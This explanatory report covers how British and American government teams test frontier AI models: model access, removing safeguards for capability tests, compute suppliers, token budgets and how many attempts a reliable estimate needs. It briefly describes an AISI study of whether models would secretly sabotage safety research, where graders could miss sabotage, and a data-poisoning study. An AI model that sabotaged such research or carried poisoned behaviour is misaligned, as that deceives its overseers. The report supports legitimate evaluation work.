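# Computing power and model access in government AI testing

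## What does a government AI testing team need in order to run a test?

Several governments have teams that test advanced AI models. These teams check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether its safeguards would prevent this. The models belong to the companies that train them (developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a testing team usually has to get access from the developer.

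Britain's testing team is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million but didn't specify over how many years, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. AISI doesn't license models. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes it as "not a regulator" and gives it no responsibility for release decisions.

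The American team is much smaller and has had three names. It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a partly machine-written wiki. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left it in NIST, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the title of its official page, and uses that name in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft testing guidance. The likely reason is an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA cites that order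 for rewording its own public pages, including Friesen's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). CAISI is still the more convenient name because most of the body's agreements and assessments carry it.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. It has no permanent leader; the head of NIST is also its acting director. It is tasked with making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Like AISI, it has no power to approve or block models.

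### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network built to be attacked). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. AISI built it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. In April a model had become the first to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in, so a model that gets through has found a weakness they did not plant.

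A test requires a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until they turn input text into useful output text. Running one of the largest models takes a rack of specialised processors (GPUs), and the processor time is called compute. Testers don't need to hold the weights. Developers commonly keep them on machines that they own or rent, and a tester's software sends and receives text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over a network. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and the length and price of a test run are both based on the number of tokens. In this case AISI tested three OpenAI models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

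Customers get these models with safeguards, meaning the refusals a developer trains into a model and the filters the developer places around it. AISI ran all three with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore show what the models can do, and AISI warns that they don't show what a member of the public would get.

On its own, a model only produces text, so testers wrap it in software that lets it take the actions needed to attack a network. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which described the institute's methods in 2024, lists the parts of this "scaffolding": a set of tools, a procedure for prompting the model, and error handling that helps it recover from failures. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. The loop stops when the model reaches its goal or uses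 up its token budget, the cap on how much it may read and write in one attempt. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a framework that it built and makes available for free.

The agent's commands have to run in a sandbox, a set of isolated computers where the agent can break things without doing harm. The sandbox may be one virtual machine for a simple task, but for a cyber range it is a whole company network.

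The team also needs to repeat each test, because the same model may take a different path each time, so one success or failure is weak evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The gap between the Astra models and Sol is clear, but even a perfect score leaves some doubt about a model's true success rate, since a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still solve all 12 about one time in twenty.

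Scoring is easy when the result is yes or no. In many of AISI's simpler cyber tasks, the agent succeeds if it finds a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a target system. A long attack on a network needs finer measures to distinguish an agent that nearly succeeded from one that never started. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two. Testers can divide the attack into checkpoints and count how many the agent passes, or have another model read the record of each run and summarise where the agent got stuck, which helps when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. AISI also uses models to grade written answers, with marking schemes by domain experts, and calibrates these graders against scores from human experts.

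AISI starts work on the final report before the model arrives. Staff document and approve the design of the experiment, the scoring rules and the general form of the results, so that they can spend a short testing period on testing. For Zero Energy, AISI published a summary and a longer paper. It disclosed that no defenders were responding to the attack and that a set-up error gave the agents more starting access than intended, both of which make the models look more capable.

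### The inputs, and who supplies them

The developer supplies the model, unless it has published the weights. The developer also has to agree in advance to testing before release, usually under a voluntary agreement.

Testers need computing power to run the model and to run the sandboxes, and the two have different suppliers. When testers reach a model through an API, it runs on GPUs that belong to the developer or to a cloud company the developer uses. The number and speed of attempts then depend on how much compute that supplier will provide. This can affect results, as AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Testers normally provide the sandboxes themselves, on rented cloud machines or government computers. AISI has priority access to the UK's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI.

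Where a model runs can determine how much testing it gets. Government testers ran only selected evaluations on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, because of how it was hosted, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. They estimated its overall ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the American models in the comparison. Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

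Permission to remove safeguards also comes from the developer. Without it, a failed test may mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it refused. Testers can try to talk the model out of refusing, but that takes days they may not have, and if it only partly works, the same doubt remains. AISI therefore asks for both the version meant for the public and a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse. It also asks to be able to switch the surrounding filters on and off, and to train the model further on AISI's own examples (fine-tuning).

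These requests are part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Better prompts, better tools and extra training can all raise a model's score. A careless tester may report that a model can't do something when they haven't found out how to get the model to do it. AISI said in 2024 that it was still a long way from claiming to find the most a determined attacker could get a model to do.

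Developers have information that shortens this search, and hardly anyone else has it for an unreleased model. AISI wants regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best, covering what the model can do, which elicitation methods work on it, which safeguards the company plans and how the model scored on internal tests.

The developer also controls the time available, since it picks the release date. AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check the results and write them up. Standard tests add manual work and take one to two weeks. The deepest tier, in which experts probe the model at length and sometimes run trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. AISI called the tiers an ideal to work towards. To cope with tight deadlines, it was considering doing most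 of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but how similar the two must be was an open scientific question.

Governments supply the staff, along with very sensitive knowledge that no company has, for instance about how real attackers work. The founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these need such knowledge. The difference in budgets also shows in staffing, because automated tests scale cheaply but expert probing needs people.

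### Depth and independence

A missing or borrowed input can make a test shallower, so that the result understates what the model can do or has a wide margin of error. It can also make the test less independent by giving influence over the result to someone with a stake in it, such as the developer, the testers' own government or a foreign one.

| Input | How a shortage reduces depth | How the supply can reduce independence |
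| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | No test, or a test only after release | The developer picks which version to lend, and to whom |
| Compute to run the model | Fewer attempts, smaller token budgets | The developer can ration use, or record the test questions |
| Compute for sandboxes | Simpler, less realistic tasks | Little, unless the supplier is also a developer |
| Permission to remove safeguards | Refusals hide ability | The developer decides how much ability testers see |
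| Information about the model | Weaker elicitation | Testers lean on the developer's own account |
| Time before release | Automated tests only | The developer sets the deadline |
| Expert staff | Less manual probing | Past or hoped-for jobs at developers |

A test can lose depth without losing independence. The hosting arrangement for Kimi K3 limited how deeply the testers could examine the model, but nothing in TechInformed's account suggests that anybody steered the result. A gift of model credits can add depth while reducing independence. The Treasury package that gave AISI its £120 million also created an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to test AI models. A testing team that took such a gift could run far more attempts, but it would depend on two of the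 companies it was judging.

Some inputs can make a test more thorough but less independent. A developer's internal test results help AISI calibrate its own, but AISI also learns from them what the developer thinks the right answer is. Testers who use a developer's API don't need their own GPUs, but their test questions pass through the developer's machines. A developer that kept the questions could learn what the government looks for, or even train a later model on them, so AISI asks for guarantees that developers won't log its tests.

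AISI aims to be independent of AI companies but also to work with them. In its founding paper, it promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", because outsiders could not verify the results of companies' own tests. A year later, it said one benefit of its work was that it acts as a "constructive partner" to developers, who can fix the weaknesses it reports. Companies have good reason to give such a partner access, and would have less reason if AISI could also block their products.

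Governments can also threaten a testing team's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that this could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings to please the tech industry. Others think it could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money, which would pay for deeper tests. Both could be right. Foreign law also matters for AISI, because all three models it ran on Zero Energy came from one American company, which is subject to American law.

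## Whose computers do government testers use?

A government test usually runs on computers that belong to different owners. A closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, runs on the developer's servers. Rented cloud machines usually run the sandboxes and the software that manages the tests and stores the results. State-funded supercomputers become useful when testers have a model's weights and can run or train the model themselves. Where each part of a test runs matters because a machine's owner can decide who uses it, how much and when.

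### Closed models stay on the developer's servers

One AISI study shows how much of a test can depend on developers' servers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would secretly sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. One of the Anthropic models was a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The researchers found no clear sabotage.

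AISI needed developers' models both as test subjects and to run the test. It built its scenarios on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model tests another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and made up the replies from the simulated tools, and a language model did the first round of grading. The team chose Sonnet 4.5 because it did best in early trials, but it was also one of the four models under test, so it helped to test itself and other Anthropic models. People then read a sample of the transcripts that the grader had flagged as sabotage and judged every one a false alarm. This check could show whether the grader was too harsh, but not whether it had missed sabotage.

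Access to the preview was also limited. AISI wanted to know whether its simulated workplace looked more realistic to models than the basic version of Petri, but the team used the released Opus 4.5 for this comparison instead of the preview, "due to availability issues". The team expects the result to hold for the preview because the two versions scored similarly on related measures. That assumption is reasonable, but testers who held the weights wouldn't have needed to make it.

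The paper doesn't mention Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer. The four models couldn't have run on it anyway, because their developers keep the weights.

### AISI's rented platform

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the testing system it had spent two years building. The system runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The Playbook divides the system into five layers.

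A researcher starts in the layer called Run, which provides a machine to work on, data, computing power and a way to turn a finished tool into an application others can use. The researcher then writes the test in Evaluate, the layer that contains the Inspect framework. Evaluate keeps tests repeatable and lets AISI compare models from different developers. If the test involves an agent, Isolate provides the sandbox, with stronger containment for riskier work.

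When a test needs a closed model, researchers send their requests through Connect, which sits between them and the developers' APIs. Connect lets AISI audit its staff's requests and control their spending. Logged requests have also been used in research. For the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues reconstructed examples of ordinary work to compare with their simulations, using logged requests that AISI staff had sent to Anthropic while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

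The fifth layer, Scale, gives researchers access to supercomputers for running the largest open-weight models, which AISI can host itself. Connect uses the developers' computers, and the other layers run mainly on machines that AISI rents.

AISI keeps two separate copies of the platform on AWS, one for trying out changes and one for real work. It built them with Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, a tool for describing cloud machines in code. With this code, AISI can rebuild the platform quickly on AWS, but it would have to rewrite much of the code to move to another provider.

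Inspect is easier to move. METR, a nonprofit that also tests advanced models, has built its own cloud platform on top of it. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, dropped its in-house framework after trying Inspect for three months. Other governments have also adopted Inspect and AISI's sandbox tools, so AISI supplies software to other testers.

The platform leaves AISI paying both to rent machines and to use developers' models. AISI's headline budget of £66 million a year covers both as well as salaries, so the total doesn't show which of the two costs more. The split matters because a team can shop around for machines, but to use closed models it has to pay the few companies that make them.

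### Cloud companies that also build models

Amazon also has a stake in the models. Through its Bedrock service, AWS offers cloud customers Amazon's own models alongside those of Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Mistral. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and all three train their own models. A cloud company could therefore gain or lose from a test that runs on its machines.

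A cloud company could read the test questions that government testers store on its computers, as a developer can when its own servers receive them. But customers can encrypt their data, and a cloud company that read a government's files would put a much larger business at risk.

A cloud company could also limit how much computing power testers can rent. Sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors, which many companies rent out, so a provider that restricted AISI's supply would be more likely to lose a customer than to change a result. GPUs are scarcer, and a team that rents them to run an open-weight model competes with the provider's other customers and its own AI work. In a shortage, the team might have to cut the number of attempts even if nobody at the provider wanted to influence the test.

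An episode in June 2026 suggests that testers can lose access to a developer's models even when a cloud company offers them on its own machines. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, recounts how the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their launch. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer worldwide, and they disappeared from the major clouds too, including Amazon's. The ban covered models, not rented machines, so it gave no reason for a foreign tester's sandboxes to stop working, but the agents in them would have had no model to run on.

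Washington and Anthropic made those decisions, not Amazon. AISI's descriptions of its platform contain no sign of interference by Amazon, and the security flaws AISI found there came from AISI's own set-up. For tests of closed models, the developer's control over the model looks like a much bigger problem than the cloud company's conflict of interest. The conflict matters more when testers rent GPUs to run open-weight models that compete with the provider's own.

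Chip companies have a related conflict, because developers are among their biggest customers. In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in Britain, at $50 million a year for five years. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists several recipients, including Imperial College London and BOLD, a research lab that Imperial, Oxford and University College London founded. It doesn't list AISI. The researchers will get the computing power through cloud companies that work with Nvidia, so they depend on Nvidia keeping its promise each year. Nvidia also made the chips in Isambard-AI, but those are already in Bristol and would be much harder for Nvidia to take back.

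### Britain's public supercomputers

Britain's public AI computers belong to a programme called the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The government runs it with two universities, several hardware companies and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research.

The larger machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. According to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, it contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU. The chips sit in 1,362 nodes of four. Every second, they can together do more than 21 billion billion of the simple calculations that AI models use. The university took the machine from funding to full operation in under two years, and it was open to academia and industry from the summer of 2025.

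The smaller machine was Dawn at the University of Cambridge. DSIT and UKRI's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025) gives its size as 1,024 Intel GPUs. UKRI took Dawn off its list of available machines on 15 October 2026 and replaced it with Zenith, also in Cambridge. Dell built Zenith with the chip company AMD for £36 million, and Hazell puts its performance at about six times Dawn's.

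Testers need machines of this kind because a large open-weight model won't fit on one chip. In the first phase of Isambard-AI, each four-chip node had 384 gigabytes of fast GPU memory, according to UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025). A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill most of the GPU memory on three nodes.

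Official figures for the cost of AIRR vary with what they cover. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, gives £250 million for the initial stage. A government call for researchers, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), puts the first phase at £300 million. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* puts government investment at more than £350 million by 2030, including money not yet spent.

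#### How researchers get time

UKRI awards time in GPU hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour. The award sizes below come from UKRI, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. The last column converts each award into the number of chips it would keep running continuously.

| Route | Who it is for | GPU hours | Period | Chips kept busy |
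| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | UK researchers, including first-time users | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 |
| Innovator | Research teams pushing AI capabilities | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Science projects in priority areas | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |

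A Gateway award is small for a team that wants to test a large model. The trillion-weight model above needs 12 chips, so running it continuously would use up the award's 10,000 hours in about five weeks. The largest open access award is big enough for serious training and would take about 3% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

Gateway applicants get a light review from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Reviewers ask what is new about the project, who will benefit and whether it fits government priorities, then sort applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, with priority for newcomers and a partly random draw if there isn't enough for everyone. Some applicants in the middle tier may also get time through a draw. UKRI aims to make awards every fortnight and to get successful applicants onto a machine about a month after they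 apply.

Applying for access through the Gateway would be too slow for testing a model before release. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for a standard test, so the test period could end before an applicant got access.

#### What AISI does with its priority

AISI has priority access to the public machines, so it presumably avoids this queue. Plans for Isambard-AI in April 2024 already listed the institute, under its old name, alongside the research funders' schemes and the university's own share of the machine.

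AISI also has enough time on Isambard-AI to share some with outside researchers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper on a way of training models, the philanthropically funded group Geodesic Research thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI and says it made the work possible. Even with a public supercomputer, the researchers relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers to generate text and grade results, using credits from the two companies.

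AISI's best-known project on the machine is a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data to corrupt its behaviour. Oliver Ilott, a senior official responsible for AI, described it at London Tech Week in June 2026, according to Hazell. AISI did the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Researchers can't do this kind of experiment through an ordinary API, because they have to control the model's training data and then examine the result. A public supercomputer lets them run the experiment without using a company's training cluster, although a developer was still a partner in this study.

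Neither project tested a company's model before release. The Scale layer of AISI's platform suggests a third use, hosting open-weight models for testing. A government can use its own supercomputer to learn how models behave in general and to test models that anyone can download, but not to test closed models.

#### The money went away and came back

AISI's priority is only as useful as the machines it applies to, and those depend on government budgets. In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced. About £500 million was for expanding AIRR and £800 million for a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers argued that the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it, and Salmon describes a long dispute between the parties over whether the Edinburgh funding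 had ever existed. Work on Isambard-AI went ahead.

The government changed course within six months. In January 2025 it promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it later committed £1 billion to the expansion, twice what it had shelved for AIRR. Edinburgh is now due to get £750 million for a national supercomputer. For AIRR, at least, the main effect of the cut was delay rather than lost funding, but a testing team that had planned around the shelved projects would have had to make new plans.

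The government's main purchase of new capacity is a £750 million AI supercomputer that will mix several kinds of chip and should start work in 2030. In July 2026 the government added a "cloud access call" to its *AI Research Resource* (2025) page. The name suggests that AIRR may offer time on commercial clouds as well as on its own machines. If so, some public compute would come from the same sort of company AISI already rents from.

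Until then AISI shares Isambard-AI with a growing number of other users. Salmon reported that universities alone ran 414 projects on AIRR in the period covered by an evaluation that BIST commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. The consultants found that capacity had been enough to meet demand but was starting to look tight. One reason is Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund for British start-ups. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that companies in the fund can get up to a million GPU hours each, about 2% of the machine's annual capacity. If ten companies each used the full million hours within a year, they would take a fifth of that capacity.

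Giving AISI priority has little effect on other users while a machine has spare capacity. When the machine is full, officials have to decide whether an AISI study should delay a start-up that another part of government is paying to support. Britain's demand for AI computing may also grow faster than the public supply. Technopolis, another consultancy working for BIST, estimated that Britain uses 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is roughly a thirtyfold increase, while AIRR is planned to grow twentyfold. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million GPU hours a year, roughly a thousandth of what Britain uses now.

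Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably over-represented people who already use the national machines. Either way, most British AI work runs on private machines or commercial clouds, and so does most testing.

### What American testers can borrow

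The United States has far more public computing power than Britain, but its biggest public machines belong to the Energy Department's national laboratories, not to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In November 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported the opening of Lux, the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Lux has ties to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and its uses range from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. A testing team that wanted time on a machine like this would have to compete with the scientists it was built for.

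CAISI has worked with the laboratories before. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department put it in charge of a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, and ten national laboratories took part. The laboratories can offer both computers and nuclear weapons experts. This kind of arrangement allows deeper testing without making the team more dependent on developers, but it gives another part of government a say in what the team can do.

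The National AI Research Resource is the closest American counterpart to AIRR. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on federal machines, and computing credits and services from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant more for outside researchers than for government testers. If CAISI used it, some of the resources could come from companies whose models CAISI tests.

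CAISI could also rent or buy computers, but its $10 million annual budget has to pay for staff too. Zenith alone cost more than four times that budget, and Nvidia's gift to British researchers is worth five times that budget each year. Its small budget gives CAISI a strong reason to prefer tests that run on servers belonging to another agency or to the developer.

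## How much computing does a reliable test take?

Before a test starts, the testers decide how long each attempt may last and how many attempts to run. These choices determine most of the compute the test will use. If attempts are too short, the model looks weaker than it is. If there are too few, the testers can't tell how often the model would succeed.

### How a token budget hides ability

An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so long tasks use up the token budget quickly. Testers score an attempt that runs out of tokens as a failure, even if the agent was a few steps from success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

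Testers set budgets anyway, to control costs and keep results comparable. The budgets did little harm until late 2025, because models tended to lose track of their work and fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly made failed attempts longer. That changed for cyber tasks around November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026.

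A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, compares the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A task that takes a person ten times as long took an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The tasks varied a lot around this trend, and human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. The longest tasks are often the ones a government most wants to test, because real attacks on company networks can take human experts days or weeks.

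### What happened when AISI raised the budget

AISI did the March study with the security firm Irregular. Each ran some of its private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which replaces an agent's older notes with a summary so it can keep going. Irregular used a similar method.

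The recent models succeeded more often, and solved some tasks for the first time, when given budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Older models also improved, but by less.

On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain took more computing than the last. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take about 100 million tokens in total.

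AISI listed several reasons for caution. The study covered only cyber tasks, couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it, and included too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. Results from METR suggested that some software tasks might not benefit in the same way.

#### The two simulated networks

AISI has also run long attempts on two older cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones is the small company network that a model first completed in April 2026. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

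McFadyen and colleagues at AISI looked at how five models did on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The oldest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could go no further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off only after completing most of the steps. The three in between were still improving near the limit, so even 100 million tokens didn't show how far they could get.

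#### Beyond cyber tasks

McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in other subjects. They ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The models got much larger budgets than usual, used compaction and could submit a new answer up to 999 times. Each model made ten attempts at each task and was told whether its answers were right in only five of them. The models made almost 24,000 attempts in total.

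The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget beyond the top of its usual range.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget, at most | Budget in the study | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
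| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains are averages of results whose spread is almost as large as the gains. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so a few problems could change that score a lot.

On the two software benchmarks, the gain from a larger budget depends on the starting point. AISI reported a gain of about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are smaller because testers already allow as many as 7 or 16 million tokens on these benchmarks, which usually captures most of the improvement. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving slowly at the limit.

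Longer attempts barely changed scores on HealthBench. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. An agent answering a medical question gets no such feedback. This would also explain why extra compute makes such a difference on cyber tests. All ten models that AISI ran on its separate cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. These studies didn't include tests for biological or chemical weapons, so it is less clear how much a tight compute budget would weaken those tests.

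Telling a model whether its answers are right can also raise its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. The feedback is fair in a hacking test, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. On tasks where a real user couldn't check the answer, it could make a model look more useful than it would be.

Researchers outside AISI have found weaker effects. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks as budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gains shrank. Beyond a certain length, starting several separate attempts was more efficient than continuing one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ten models plateaued on a broad mix of tasks. That study left out the methods AISI relied on to compress the agent's notes, which may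 explain part of the disagreement. The evidence that longer attempts help looks solid for cyber tasks but uncertain for agents in general.

#### The measured pace of progress

Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks this with a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that a model can complete 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When it recalculated with 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the same correction applied to the earlier estimate, the horizon would double about every three months.

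The trend gets steeper because newer models gain more from a large budget. For the best models in the July study, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A testing team that kept its old budget would get comparable results, but would underestimate both the newest models and the speed of change. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models across the same wide range of budgets and reporting how the score changes with the budget.

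Few testers publish enough detail to show how much computing their tests used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the five public benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't give the number of attempts the model had at each task. A government team comparing a developer's score with its own may not know how much computing produced the developer's score.

### How many attempts are enough

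Testing one model on 100 cyber tasks, with 10 attempts at each, would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average of about $10 per attempt. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, and every attempt cost less than $60. Irregular's costs varied more, from under $1 for an easy challenge to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Suppose the model solves one of these tasks in 6 of its 10 attempts. Its estimated success rate is 60%, but luck can greatly affect the result of so few attempts. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of plausible true success rates, runs from about 31% to 83%.

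Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many attempts, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. With 24 successes in 40 attempts, the range is about 45% to 74%, a little over half as wide as before. To halve it again, the team would need about 160 attempts. The bill for all 100 tasks would rise from $10,000 to $40,000 and then to $160,000.

In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3. Even if the two models were equally able, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four.

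The team needs much less computing to get a good estimate of the average score. If the model succeeded in 600 of the 1,000 attempts, its average on these 100 tasks would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Repeated attempts matter more for testing whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing, as on a cyber range.

Rare successes are the hardest to measure. If a model can carry out an attack one time in twenty, a test of 10 attempts would show no successes about 60% of the time, and testers would probably conclude that the model couldn't do it. They would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Missing a rare success matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one.

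Testers with a fixed number of tokens must choose between longer attempts and more attempts, and AISI has moved towards longer ones. On its cyber tasks, older models averaged 10 attempts with up to 2.5 million tokens each. Models released since August 2025 have averaged 5 attempts with up to 50 million. This seems reasonable, since a short attempt at a long task is likely to fail however often testers repeat it. With only 5 attempts, though, 3 successes would be compatible with any true success rate from about 23% to 88%.

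### Stopping early to save compute

A normal test gives every task the same number of attempts, even when the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that stops testing the parts of a benchmark where more attempts would add little information.

The tool works within AISI's Inspect framework. After each batch of results, it estimates the model's success rate, and how uncertain that estimate is, for individual tasks and for groups of tasks. It uses the results on one task to make the estimates for others in the group more precise. Testing stops early if the range of likely success rates becomes narrow enough or stops changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned length.

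In the example above, suppose the model always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 40 and sometimes solves the remaining 20. If the tool stopped after five attempts on each of the 40 easy tasks, it would free 200 attempts, worth about $2,000. The team could use them to double the attempts on each of the 20 uncertain tasks.

Tasks the model has not solved need more care, because a single rare success could be the most important result of the test. When the estimated success rate drops below 1%, optstop requires more data before it stops.

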